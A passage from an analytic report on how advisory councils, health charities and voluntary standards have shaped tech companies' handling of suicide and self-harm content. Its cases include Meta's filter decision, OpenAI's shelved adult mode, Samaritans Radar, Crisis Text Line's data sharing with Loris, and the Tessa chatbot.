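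Zuckerberg gave two reasons, free expression and weak evidence. In a deposition that a New Mexico jury watched in March 2026, he said he cared about "not cracking down on the ways that people can express themselves". He also said he had heard only anecdotal examples, none of which convinced him that the filters would clearly do harm, according to Lee (2026), in *'That's not what we're trying to do'*. In Los Angeles he said he had a "high bar" for blocking features that people use to express themselves.

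Meta would let other people's filters stay on Instagram but still would not make such filters itself or recommend them to users. According to Hinchliffe, one employee, a mother of two, emailed Zuckerberg that she respected and supported his decision but did not think it was "the right call".

Zuckerberg's first reason deserves some weight, because raising a concern is weaker than recommending a ban, and it is unclear from reports of the trial how many of the 18 wanted one. A company may also reasonably consider matters outside its advisers' field, which for most health experts include free expression.

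The argument that the evidence was weak is less persuasive. Zuckerberg asked for clear evidence of harm before restricting the filters, which meant that any doubt favoured keeping them. Some of the most useful evidence would presumably have come from Instagram's own records of who used the filters and what else those users did and reported. Advisers without such records will struggle to provide clear evidence, even when their concerns are sound.

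The final policy was still stricter than no policy, and declining to recommend the filters probably reduced the number of teenagers who came across them without looking for them. It is unclear whether any of the experts had proposed this compromise, so their advice may or may not have influenced it.

### OpenAI's council and the plan for erotic content

OpenAI said in early September 2025 that it had begun to convene a council of experts in youth development, mental health and human-computer interaction. The council would advise on products, research and policy, but OpenAI wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it "remains accountable for the choices we make", so the members would have no veto.

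On 14 October it presented the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* listed eight members:

- David Bickham of Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard, who studies young people's use of social media
- Mathilde Cerioli, a cognitive neuroscientist at the nonprofit everyone.AI
- Munmun De Choudhury, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech who works on technology and mental health
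- Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychologist at Hunter College
- Sara Johansen of Stanford
- David Mohr of Northwestern, who studies digital treatment for depression and anxiety
- Andrew Przybylski of Oxford
- Robert Ross, a former paediatrician and health-foundation president

None of the council's members specialized in suicide prevention. This was surprising because OpenAI had already consulted some of them about how to notify parents when a teenager seemed to be in acute distress. The company could get this expertise from its separate Global Physician Network, which includes people who work in crisis intervention. But the council was the group that OpenAI later briefed about its most disputed plan.

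Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults, a feature that became known as "adult mode". Altman had not warned his employees, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The council had met OpenAI's staff in person the week before, but its members presumably didn't know about the plan either.

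Altman defended the feature on the grounds of adult autonomy. He wanted to "treat adult users like adults", and wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He also suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, according to the Journal. Critics asked how OpenAI would keep children out. OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it was building a system to predict users' ages. ChatGPT would treat users as under 18 if the system could not confidently predict their age, and adults could then prove their age.

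OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and its members unanimously objected. They argued that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence on the chatbot, and that minors would find ways to access it. One member mentioned ChatGPT users who had died by suicide after forming intense attachments to the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it meant to go ahead. Summaries of the Journal's report differ on whether the members held a formal vote, and Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes only a unanimous warning.

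OpenAI's own tests supported the second objection. At one point the age-prediction system was mistaking minors for adults about 12% of the time. About 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week, so that error rate could have let in about 12 million. OpenAI's promise to treat uncertain cases as minors would not have helped, because the system had classified these teenagers as adults. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

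The objection about emotional dependence is harder to assess because nobody had long-term evidence on erotic chatbots. The members based their judgement on research into similar subjects, much as the experts on filters had done. OpenAI's employees had raised related worries, including that people would use the chatbots compulsively or in place of real relationships.

### Why OpenAI postponed the feature

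OpenAI had planned to release adult mode in December 2025 and then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*, a spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on "work that is a higher priority for more users", such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and more personalised, but still intended to release the feature.

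On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. A spokesperson confirmed to the newspaper that it was "on hold", according to Business Today (2026). The Decoder reported in *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* that people inside the company had discussed scrapping it.

By then OpenAI had many reasons to shelve erotic ChatGPT. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives several, citing the Financial Times. Engineers had struggled to get reliable sexual content from models trained to avoid it. When they used training data that included such content, the models also described illegal acts, which were hard to filter out. Some employees doubted that the project fitted OpenAI's mission, and some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation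 for a "relatively small upside". OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and that same week it told investors the lawsuits were among the main risks to its business.

The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. The timing fits this better than it fits the theory that OpenAI simply took its council's advice, since the company heard the advice in January and was still working towards a launch two months later. However, one of the council's two main objections, emotional dependence, did appear in OpenAI's stated position. The company now wanted "long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments" before it decided. Employees had voiced similar concerns, so the council may not have been responsible for this.

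The advice may have had more effect once it was public. An investor already nervous about OpenAI's reputation would have had more to worry about after a national newspaper reported that the company's own well-being advisers unanimously opposed the product. This is a guess, because the available accounts don't say when the investors objected or what prompted them.

In September 2026, the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic content. The pause will not have lasted two years, the threshold for a lasting change, until March 2028. It is also weak evidence of whether OpenAI would follow its advisers at real expense. The company gave up whatever growth Altman expected, which some of its investors thought was small.

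OpenAI has continued to use the council. In February 2026, a month after the dispute, it wrote in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it was working closely with the council's experts on a new safety feature, which it launched in May. By June, the web page that had introduced the council, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), listed only six members. Johansen and Przybylski were missing, and the page gave no explanation. They may have left for reasons unrelated to adult mode.

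### Does a council without a veto only lend credibility?

Rubæk's complaint that Meta's panel was for show can be turned into a general argument against councils of this kind:

1. The company controls the council, because it picks the members, chooses what to ask them and can dissolve the group.
2. Ignoring the council costs the company little, because the advice is private and the members cannot block anything.
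3. So when the advice conflicts with the company's interests, the company will ignore it.
4. When the advice doesn't conflict with those interests, the company would have done the same thing anyway.
5. The public nevertheless trusts the company more for having a council.

If all five premises are true, the council only improves the company's reputation. The table compares the four groups on the features relevant to the first two premises.

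| | Meta's suicide and self-harm group | Twitter's council | Meta's experts on filters | OpenAI's council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | Meta | Twitter, which also dissolved it | Meta | OpenAI |
| Sees decisions before they are made | Some changes to the rules | Unclear; it no longer existed when the helpline prompt disappeared | Apparently, before Meta lifted the ban | Before the launch, but after the public announcement |
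| Sees company data | No public sign of it | No public sign of it | No public sign of it | Unclear; OpenAI briefed it on the plan |
| Advice published | Only in the company's summaries | Not routinely | Not until a trial | Not until a press report |
| Can block a decision | No | No | No | No |

The first premise is true of all four groups. The second is true when the company makes its decision but can become false later. Rubæk resigned and spoke to a newspaper, the Journal found out what OpenAI's council had said, and a lawyer questioned Zuckerberg about the 18 experts in front of a jury. Each episode embarrassed a company that had set aside its advisers' views. But a company can't predict such embarrassment, and may reasonably bet that it won't happen. The embarrassment can also come too late to affect the product, as it did with the filters.

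Companies seem to follow unwelcome expert advice when other pressures make it harder to ignore. Meta lifted its ban on the filters, and OpenAI carried on after January. But Facebook accepted its experts' warning about graphic images in 2019, when the British press was already asking why Instagram allowed them. OpenAI stopped once investors, engineers and lawsuits were adding to the pressure from its council.

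The fourth premise is the weakest because it assumes that a company already knows how to do what it wants. OpenAI's parental controls are a counterexample. They let parents link their account to a teenager's, turn off certain features and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. OpenAI was already building them when it asked individual council members which controls to build first and how best to notify parents. OpenAI says their feedback shaped the tone of the alerts, to make them feel caring and respectful to the whole family.

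OpenAI had no commercial reason to prefer a cold or frightening alert, but it needed people who knew how a parent might react to one. A badly worded alert could lead to an argument when a teenager most needs support. This influence was modest but more than symbolic, though the evidence for it comes from the company.

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, launched in May 2026, is similar. An adult user can name a friend or relative, who must agree to the role. If automated monitoring picks up signs of serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained staff then review the case, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. If they share the concern, the company sends the contact a short notice that includes none of the chat.

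This design avoids much of what critics disliked about Facebook's suicide detection, because users choose to take part and the alert goes to someone they trust instead of the police. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) credits the council, the American Psychological Association and others, and quotes De Choudhury calling the feature an encouraging step, but it does not specify who contributed which details. OpenAI had already listed connecting users with trusted contacts as a priority in August 2025, before it named the council, although it had been informally consulting many of the future members. The council probably did more to refine the idea than to originate it.

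Advice on the tone of an alert to parents helps only if the alert arrives. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American charity Common Sense Media, published its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alerts arrived. Alerts might work better on accounts with a longer history, but nothing OpenAI has published suggests that the council sees figures on how often they fail to arrive.

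There is less evidence for the fifth premise than one might expect. Companies act as if councils impress people. Meta pointed to its advisers when one of them resigned, and OpenAI names its council when it launches safety features. It is less clear whether parents or regulators are persuaded. A company that wants a council only for show also takes a risk when it appoints people with reputations of their own. OpenAI's council arguably ended up hurting the company's credibility to some extent, because it gave critics of adult mode a unanimous verdict and a memorable phrase.

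Advisory councils can do more than lend a company credibility. They can improve products it already wants to build and strengthen other people's objections to products it shouldn't build, but they cannot be relied on to stop a company by themselves. A veto might have stopped adult mode in January 2026. It would not have solved Rubæk's problem, because nobody at Meta had proposed leaving banned images on Instagram, so she had no decision to block.

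## Guidelines, shared tools and ratings written by health organisations

Meta and OpenAI chose which experts to consult and what to ask them. By contrast, a health organisation that publishes its own standard decides what it covers, and any journalist, parent or regulator can compare a company's conduct with it, even if the company never asked for advice. Companies can still ignore the standard. The organisations are also less independent than this suggests, because companies have paid for some of the work, helped to develop it or supplied the technology.

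### Samaritans' guidelines for platforms

Matt Hancock, then the UK's health secretary, held a summit with technology companies at which Samaritans proposed a partnership. The partners would invest in research on how people engage with self-harm and suicide content, to inform industry guidelines. The partnership began in 2019 and became the Online Excellence Programme. The Department of Health and Social Care, Facebook, Google, Pinterest and Twitter funded it.

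Samaritans then published the guidelines in *Managing self-harm and suicide content online* (2020). They apply to search engines and to sites of any size that host users' posts. The table gives an example of a recommended practice for each of the ten principles and a way an outsider might check it.

| Principle | Example of what it asks for | How an outsider might check |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the content | Work out the risks of each feature of the site | Only with the company's help |
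| Clear accountability | Make senior staff responsible for protecting users | Only with the company's help |
| A robust policy | Define the content covered and review the rules with experts | Read the rules |
| Easy reporting | Deal first with reports about people in urgent need | Report test posts |
| Effective moderation | On busy sites, combine human moderators with AI | Upload test posts |
| Less access to harmful content | Stop algorithms from pushing it and block harmful searches | Use test accounts |
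| Support for users | Direct people in distress to help that is open all day, every day | Search for relevant terms |
| Sensitive communication | Send concise messages that do not judge the user | Read the messages |
| Collaboration and transparency | Share how many views rule-breaking content gets | See whether the figures exist |
| Staff wellbeing | Give moderators training and psychological support | Ask the staff |

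Samaritans' position on removing posts was close to that of the experts Facebook had consulted the year before. It advised platforms that take down a post to tell the user why, how to post again safely and where to find support. It also advised them to suspend an account only as a last resort, because the account may be the user's only source of support.

Some of the guidelines' wording is stricter than the companies' own. Samaritans asks platforms to turn off suggestions based on what a user has viewed for self-harm and suicide content, whereas Meta says only that it tries not to recommend such posts. But the guidelines set no figures, such as a time limit for moderators to answer reports or a maximum amount of harmful content, perhaps because no single number would suit both a hobby forum and Instagram. A company can therefore claim to follow most of the guidelines with little risk of being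 proved wrong.

In Samaritans' *The new guidelines set out how to safely manage self-harm and suicide*, an Instagram executive welcomed the guidelines and thanked the charity for its help with existing policies, and a Pinterest executive hoped to learn how the company might improve. Neither promised to adopt the guidelines. Nadine Dorries, the minister for suicide prevention, urged platforms to do so immediately but did not require it.

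### Advice, and the missing measure of compliance

Samaritans also offers companies free, confidential advice on applying the guidelines. It announced this service in 2020, although Samaritans' *Online Excellence Programme* (2025) dates the launch to April 2022. Over the next 16 months, Samaritans logged 142 cases. About 41 came from industry, mainly the major social media companies, and most of the rest came from other sources, including central and local government. It helped an app with more than 300 million users improve its messages to them, and advised a games company on how to respond when players mention suicide after a game.

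These are probably changes in practice, but the charity is describing its own work and doesn't name the companies. Confidentiality presumably makes a company more willing to admit a problem, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the company fixed it.

Samaritans commissioned a research agency, Cloud Chamber, to evaluate the programme's first phase. The agency interviewed researchers, people who had used the advisory service, and staff of Pinterest, Meta, TikTok and Twitter. One partner called the charity's involvement "really key to the development of our policies". The companies also valued quick warnings about harmful trends and search terms, which let several of them respond at once. This is good evidence that the companies listened, but weaker evidence for the evaluation's conclusion that the programme had probably reduced harmful material more quickly. Nobody can measure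 that by interviewing the companies that host the material, some of which were paying for the programme.

The 2025 report counts more than 12,000 visits to the guidelines but does not measure how many companies follow them. It cites a Swansea University survey, first published in 2022, in which 83% of the social media users questioned had been recommended self-harm content they had not searched for. That suggests platforms were not following the principle on algorithms, though some of the recommendations may predate the guidelines. Fairplay's 2025 test of Instagram gives more direct evidence. Its testers were checking Meta's promises, but they also found failures to meet Samaritans' guidelines, such as a search block that a typing error could defeat.

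Publishing compliance figures might also do harm. Lydia Grace, who managed Samaritans' work on online harms, told Fairbrother in *Safeguarding Podcast* that if a platform announced that it hosted a great deal of harmful content and removed little of it, people might go there to find it. The risk seems real and is a reason to restrict who sees the figures, but an auditor outside the company could still examine them privately and publish only whether the company had met the standard.

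The programme entered a second phase in 2023 and still advises companies and arranges for people with lived experience to test new safety features. Kell, who leads Samaritans' work on online safety, writes in *Why online safety is core to suicide prevention* that funding for this work is "becoming harder to come by". She argues that technology companies already have the tools to prevent harm but need "the expectation - and the accountability - to use them". The charity has spent several years writing and explaining voluntary guidelines, and evidently doesn't think they are enough.

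### #chatsafe and the young people who use it

Orygen's #chatsafe guidelines advise young people on subjects such as how to share an experience of suicidal thoughts and how to respond to a friend who may be at risk. A platform can promote this advice but cannot violate it, so the guidelines are more useful for guiding users than for judging companies.

Little research existed on what makes these conversations safe. *The #chatsafe project. Developing guidelines to help young people communicate safely* (Robinson, Hill and colleagues, 2018) therefore used a Delphi study, in which experts vote on the same questions more than once and see how others voted in between. The team first collected 284 pieces of advice from 73 publications and websites. It then recruited 43 suicide researchers and media specialists, and 27 people aged 18 to 25 from Orygen's youth network.

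A panel of young people and a panel of professionals rated each suggestion on a five-point scale from "essential" to "should not be included". A suggestion went into the guidelines if at least 80% of each panel considered it essential or important. If it fell just short, for example with support from 85% of the young people but only 72% of the professionals, the team showed both panels the results and asked them to vote again, with the same threshold. About 170 suggestions passed.

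The professionals could not outvote the young people, because approval required a majority of 80% in both panels. This mattered because the professionals cared somewhat more about stigmatising language and images of methods, while the young people gave more weight to content warnings and to advice on sharing their own suicidal thoughts safely. But a Delphi study only shows that people agree on advice, not that the advice works. Young people who belong to a mental health institute's network may also think more like its researchers than other teenagers do.

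For the second edition of the #chatsafe guidelines, Robinson, Thorn and colleagues (2023) held discussions with social media companies, policymakers and young people before the vote, and ended up with 191 items. Daniel Reidenberg co-wrote the paper, *#chatsafe 2.0. updated guidelines to support young people to communicate safely online*.

Researchers have tested social media posts that teach the guidelines. La Sala, Teh and colleagues (2021), in *Can a social media intervention improve online communication about suicide?*, examined whether a campaign designed with young people was safe and acceptable to them. A later pilot, *Acceptability and Potential Impact of the #chatsafe Suicide Postvention Response*, followed more than 250 young people who had been exposed to a suicide or suicide attempt. Many said afterwards that they were more willing to intervene when someone seemed at risk, and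 more confident about discussing suicide online. The pilot had no comparison group, so the researchers could not tell whether participants would have changed without seeing the posts.

Orygen designed a randomised trial to test the impact of #chatsafe. According to its entry in the Australian and New Zealand trial registry (ANZCTR), *Testing the impact of the #chatsafe social media intervention* (2022), the team enrolled 908 Australians aged 16 to 25, more than twice its target. Half were to receive links to three #chatsafe posts a week for eight weeks. The other half were to receive posts about sexual health in a similar format, so that any difference between the groups would come from the subject of the posts and not from the attention participants received. The main outcome was the change in how safely participants said they communicated about suicide online, measured with a questionnaire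 the researchers had designed for #chatsafe.

Data collection ended in May 2024. #chatsafe (2025) announced the findings in July 2025, but the registry entry does not include them. If the #chatsafe group improved more, this would show only that young people believed they were posting more safely, not what they posted or how it affected readers. A null result would also be hard to interpret, because the other group answered the same questions about suicide, and those questions alone may have made people more careful. In the Netherlands, 113 Suicide Prevention has registered a similar trial for about 400 people, according to FindATrial's *Improving safe communication about suicide for young people on social media*.

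Meta's best-documented contribution to #chatsafe is distribution. The company added the guidelines to its Safety Center in September 2020, as announced in *Offering New Ways to Support Our Community*. Orygen's *A world-first program tackling youth suicide* reports that the resources are in Meta's Help Centre in several languages and that Orygen experts sit on safety advisory boards at Meta and TikTok. Orygen's *Social media the right place for suicide prevention education, study finds* lists the Australian Government, Future Generations Global and the William Buckland Foundation as funders of the first campaign. The Australian Research Council paid for the randomised trial.

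The arrangement is useful to Orygen, which needs readers, and requires little of Meta. Promoting advice on how teenagers should post is also easier for a company than changing what its software recommends to them.

### How Thrive matches content

Thrive is a system that companies use to warn one another about harmful images and videos. The Mental Health Coalition, a group of organisations that works to reduce stigma, set it up with Meta in 2024. Snap and TikTok were the other founding members. Davis writes in *Preventing Suicide and Self-Harm Content Spreading Online* that Meta supplies the technology.

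Suppose TikTok finds a video that shows graphic self-harm. Its software calculates a hash, a numerical code that identifies the video, and TikTok shares the hash through Thrive. Snap can then compare it with hashes of videos on its own service. If one matches, Snap's staff can investigate and decide what to do under Snap's own rules. TikTok does not share the poster's name or any other information about the account.

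The simplest codes match only identical files, so anyone could defeat them by cropping an image slightly. Other codes stay similar when images look alike. If such a code has 64 binary digits, a company might treat two images as a match when their codes differ in no more than six places. A looser limit would catch more edited copies, but also more harmless images. Davis writes that Thrive is meant to find "the same or similar content", which suggests that it uses the second kind of code.

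In principle, it is worth platforms telling each other about the suicide and self-harm content they identify. Meta alone acted on more than 12 million pieces of this content between April and June 2024, and some of the worst material spreads quickly between platforms. If one company's moderators have already identified a video, other companies should be able to act before their own users see it.

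But a company can match only what another company has found and chosen to share. Instagram removed none of Digitalt Ansvar's test posts, so it would have had no codes for them to share. Thrive began with graphic images and videos and with content about viral challenges. It was not built to recognise a new image, a written comment that encourages someone to hurt themselves, or a feed that shows a teenager one sad post after another. It would not help with a chatbot's replies either, which are usually new each time.

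Because Thrive leaves out users' identities, one platform cannot use it to tell another that a particular person may be in danger. Leaving them out is still the right choice. Critics have already objected that Facebook screened its own users for suicide risk without their informed consent, and a list of suspected suicidal users that several companies could consult would be much harder to defend.

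Davis's announcement did not commit members to removing the content they match or to publishing how much they find. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether members find much through Thrive.

### Safe Online Standards

The Mental Health Coalition also launched a more ambitious project, Safe Online Standards, on 10 February 2026. It will rate platforms on how well they protect young people's mental health. Reidenberg, now managing director of the National Council for Suicide Prevention, oversaw the standards. The Coalition invited public comments in March 2024 and assembled expert committees, whose members included Jo Robinson of Orygen, Shairi Turner of Crisis Text Line and David Bickham, who later joined OpenAI's council.

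Robinson and Reidenberg have both advised Meta, and Engadget's *Meta, TikTok and Snap are participating in an online safety ratings system* reports that the coalition has also worked extensively with the company. A parent who sees the rating would want to know about these connections, but they don't show that the rating was lenient. People who have worked with Meta may know better than most where its protections fail.

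Reidenberg said the technology industry did not fund the system's development, which makes it more independent than Samaritans' programme in that respect. His statement does not cover who will pay to run the ratings once they are in regular use.

Meta, TikTok and Snap were the first to agree to a rating, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Under growing pressure, the biggest social networks agree to be rated* (2026). The Mental Health Coalition's *First ever standards and ratings to protect teen mental health online launched* also lists Discord, Google with YouTube, Pinterest, Roblox and Twitch in the first group of participants. Participation is voluntary, so the platforms with the least to gain from a rating can decline.

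The 24 standards cover five areas: a company's policies, app design, internal oversight, user education and handling of content. Companies submit internal policies and designs, and an independent panel of experts rates them. Good performers get a blue badge, and poor ones get a label stating that they cannot block harmful content. Even the best rating is only "use carefully", according to Briefly's summary of Engadget's article, and its requirements sound modest. For example, reporting tools should be easy to use, and filters should "help reduce exposure" to harmful content, which almost any filter does to some extent.

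The organisers compare the scheme to safety ratings for new cars, which are based on crash tests rather than the manufacturer's plans. If the panel relies mainly on documents, it will reward companies for describing safety features, whether or not they work. Meta, for example, could have submitted an impressive file on the safety features that mostly failed Béjar's tests in 2025.

*Protect Kids from Online Harm*, by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, describes test accounts on which researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and followed TikTok's recommendations. One account received suicide and self-harm content within five minutes. By the second hour, a quarter of the recommended posts broke TikTok's own rules. The group is campaigning for new laws, and test accounts can't establish what a typical boy sees. Still, a panel reading TikTok's policies would have found rules against this material,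 and would have had to use the app to discover that TikTok was recommending it.

No ratings appear to have come out by early December 2026, ten months after the launch. That month Haidt, Hancock and Lim (2026) wrote in *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?* that parents and policymakers still had little reliable information for comparing platforms. Haidt believes social media is a leading cause of teenagers' poor mental health, and Hancock thinks it is only one of many factors, but they agree that better data is needed. With colleagues, they are building a regular survey that asks American teenagers what harm they have experienced on each platform, modelled on the one Meta ran internally. It would measure something closer to what parents care about and wouldn't need the companies' cooperation.

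### What voluntary standards have changed

Public standards have led to some changes in practice. People who search YouTube for terms related to suicide or self-harm can find videos from Samaritans' programme in which people describe what helped them. The videos had more than 22,000 views by 2025. Meta seems to have kept #chatsafe in its help pages for well over two years. In both cases, the company added helpful material to its service without giving anything up.

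Nobody has shown that an unenforced standard led a company to make a change that significantly hurt its business, such as recommending fewer of the posts that keep people watching. Twitter failed to keep to even a less demanding measure. It had helped to fund guidelines that ask every site to direct users in distress to support, but it removed its helpline prompt in December 2022. The guidelines gave Samaritans no power to make Twitter respond to an objection.

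Guidelines are arguably a first step that becomes useful once a law requires companies to act. Samaritans makes a similar argument, noting that legislation often specifies what platforms must do but not how to do it safely. For example, a regulator that orders a company to remove more self-harm content would benefit from advice on how to do so without shaming the people who posted it. Samaritans has also begun to help with enforcement by giving Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, evidence about a site that people there could still reach.

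Even without a law, somebody could test the main platforms against the guidelines every year and publish each company's results. The principles on recommendations, searches and support are specific enough for this, and a poor score would at least embarrass a company that had paid for the guidelines. The same test could cover chatbots. Samaritans wrote for sites that host users' posts, but its advice on messages to users in distress applies just as well to chatbot replies. It recommends that messages be brief and non-judgemental, encourage the user to turn to someone they trust, and include a service that is open at any hour. A tester could check a chatbot's replies against this advice without the developer's permission.

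## Health organisations that ran the technology or profited from it

Samaritans released an app that some people with mental health problems found threatening, and withdrew it after nine days. Six years after the release, Samaritans advised platforms on how to treat users in distress. Knowing what helps a suicidal person is a different skill from building a product or handling data. Helpline volunteers learn to listen to people who have chosen to call, but software can also affect people who never chose to use it, and data-protection law applies to it even when its purpose is good.

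### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans Radar was a free web application for Twitter, launched on 29 October 2014. A digital agency called Jam built it, and academics helped choose the phrases it looked for. Once someone signed up, it scanned the public tweets of everyone they followed. If it found a phrase such as "hate myself" or "need someone to talk to", it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on how to offer support. Samaritans (2014) presented it as an online safety net, and a Twitter executive said the company was delighted.

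The people whose tweets Radar scanned had not signed up and were not told. Within days, Radar had about 3,000 subscribers and was monitoring more than 1.6 million accounts (Digiday, 2014), or over 500 per subscriber.

Samaritans argued that the alerts revealed nothing new because subscribers could already see these tweets, but this underrates how much people rely on their tweets going unnoticed. Someone with 50 followers who tweets at three in the morning can reasonably expect almost nobody to read the tweet. Radar would email it to a follower, who might be a worried friend or a stalker. Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* (2016) quotes a former Samaritans volunteer who called the app dangerous for this reason. Other critics feared that people would stop tweeting about their distress and lose the support they got from one another.

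Radar was also inaccurate, with only about 4% of its alerts genuine, according to figures in the press. It sent flagged posts straight to whoever had signed up, rather than to trained reviewers as Facebook's later system did.

At first, only organisations could ask Samaritans to exclude their tweets from Radar. After complaints, the charity let individuals opt out too, but they had to know about Radar and write to Samaritans.

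Privacy lawyers questioned whether Radar was legal. Samaritans replied that it was not a "data controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to use personal data, and that even if it was, exemptions would probably apply because lives were at stake. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, disagreed in a letter of December 2014, which the blog post Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) reproduces in full. The ICO held that Samaritans was a data controller, that some of the tweets probably contained sensitive health information, and that Radar was "unlikely to be compliant with the Data Protection Act". It added that an alert from Samaritans carries far more weight than the original tweet, and may concern someone who was never in distress.

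Samaritans spent a year on Radar, worked with leading academics in linguistics and tested the app on a large number of people. But the ICO noted that most of the testers had some connection to the project and that many were keen for it to succeed. Samaritans did not carry out a full privacy assessment, apparently because the tweets were public. It also did not hear enough from people who tweeted about their own distress.

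The app was also hard to reconcile with the charity's own principles. Basu and Jones (*Samaritans Radar*, 2015) describe confidentiality and the caller's right to self-determination as central to Samaritans' work. A person who rings the helpline decides when to talk and to whom, and Radar took both decisions away. Basu and Jones nevertheless ask in their subtitle whether Radar was the victim of a misguided privacy debate, and Samaritans had supporters in the charity sector who thought controversy was an unavoidable part of trying something new.

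Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, apologised a week later, and closed it permanently in March 2015, deleting the data. The ICO credited the charity with responding very quickly and had received no complaint indicating that anyone had suffered damage. By comparison, Lotte Rubæk said Meta had left a self-harm network running for more than three years after her criticism. A helpline can do little for people in distress who don't trust it, so it has a stronger reason than a platform to listen to criticism.

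Samaritans seems to have remembered the lesson. It spent six months asking the public and privacy experts what online support should look like, and published the findings in November 2015. Samaritans says its later programme with the platforms has had 24 advisers with lived experience, who review everything the programme produces.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line has to store its conversations because a texter may come back hours later and reach a different volunteer. These records became valuable to other people.

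In 2016 the charity's website told researchers that there would be no commercial use of its conversation data, "Never ever ever". By the end of July 2017 that promise had gone from the site, according to *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"* (2024) by Tim Reierson, a former volunteer who has campaigned for the charity to change its data practices. A for-profit company called Loris.ai was formed in November 2017 and in January 2018 received a licence to use the charity's conversations, with identifying details removed.

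Loris used them to develop software that helps customer service staff judge a customer's mood and choose a reply. Loris and Crisis Text Line had the same chief executive, Nancy Lublin. Crisis Text Line was also Loris's majority shareholder, according to one of the charity's posts, which the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction quoted. If Loris did well, the charity could take dividends or sell its stake to pay for crisis work.

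The arrangement was not secret, but few texters can have known about it until Politico reported on it on 28 January 2022. Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, called on both organisations to stop. On 31 January the charity ended the sharing and asked Loris to delete the data it had received. Crisis Text Line's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022) announced both steps and said that Loris had not accessed any of the data since the beginning of 2020.

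Crisis Text Line argued that texters had consented because each received a link to its terms at the start of the conversation and agreed to them by continuing. The data was also anonymous, and Gunther Eysenbach points out in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (2025) that research ethics boards routinely waive consent for such data. Eysenbach edits the journal that had published a paper on the charity's data sharing with academics.

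But a person in a suicidal crisis is very unlikely to read terms of service. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, asked whether the charity had "actual meaningful, emotional, fully understood consent", according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*. Some texters are children, and the data also included the volunteers' words.

The technology scholar danah boyd voted to create Loris as a member of the charity's board. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, boyd (2022) accepts that terms of service are not consent, but argues that a crisis line should sometimes use texters' data without consent. For example, when too many people text at once, software ranks their first messages so that volunteers can answer the people in most danger first. The charity improves that software by studying earlier conversations. Asking each texter for permission could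 put off people who need help, and refusing to learn from the data could lead to deaths.

That is a good argument for using the data to improve the crisis line, but a poor one for giving it to a customer service company. boyd had hoped Loris would spread the volunteers' skills so widely that fewer people would need a crisis line. But the benefit to future texters was remote, and the company's investors had more immediate interests. boyd later said the decision was wrong.

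Anonymity reduces the risk that a stranger will identify a texter, although boyd acknowledged that some risk remained. It does not address objections to the commercial use of the conversations. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, argued that no amount of scrubbing could justify extracting commercial value from them. EPIC (2022) also complained that Crisis Text Line had defended itself by quoting the group's earlier praise, which was about sharing data for academic research.

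The charity had a committee of outside experts on data ethics but apparently did not consult it about Loris. Megan Ranney, a committee member, said the charity had not told them. OpenAI at least briefed its council before the planned launch of adult mode.

There was little regulatory follow-up. Carr asked the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to investigate how the charity obtained consent. Eysenbach's review of the affair, three years later, mentions no action by the agency. Public anger had ended the arrangement within three days, without a regulator's intervention.

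Dena Trujillo, Crisis Text Line's chief executive, states in *Response From Crisis Text Line to “Commentary on ‘Protecting User Privacy’”* (2025) that the charity cut all ties with Loris in 2022 and never gained financially from sharing the data. She adds that an ethics board has overseen the charity's own research since 2023. Texters can have their records deleted by sending a single word, but only if they know the option exists.

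### Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had much less control over the chatbot Tessa than Crisis Text Line had over its own data. NEDA offered Tessa to people at risk of an eating disorder. Although the chatbot did not deal with suicide, it is a rare case of a health charity losing control of an AI product after researchers had tested it.

Tessa delivered a prevention course called Body Positive to women aged 18 to 30. The course had an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as media images of thin bodies, exercise and critical comments. The original chatbot was rule-based, choosing from replies that people had written in advance. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team that built it, told NPR that the team did not think AI was ready for these users and had designed the chatbot so that "it couldn't go off the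 rails" (Michigan Public, 2023).

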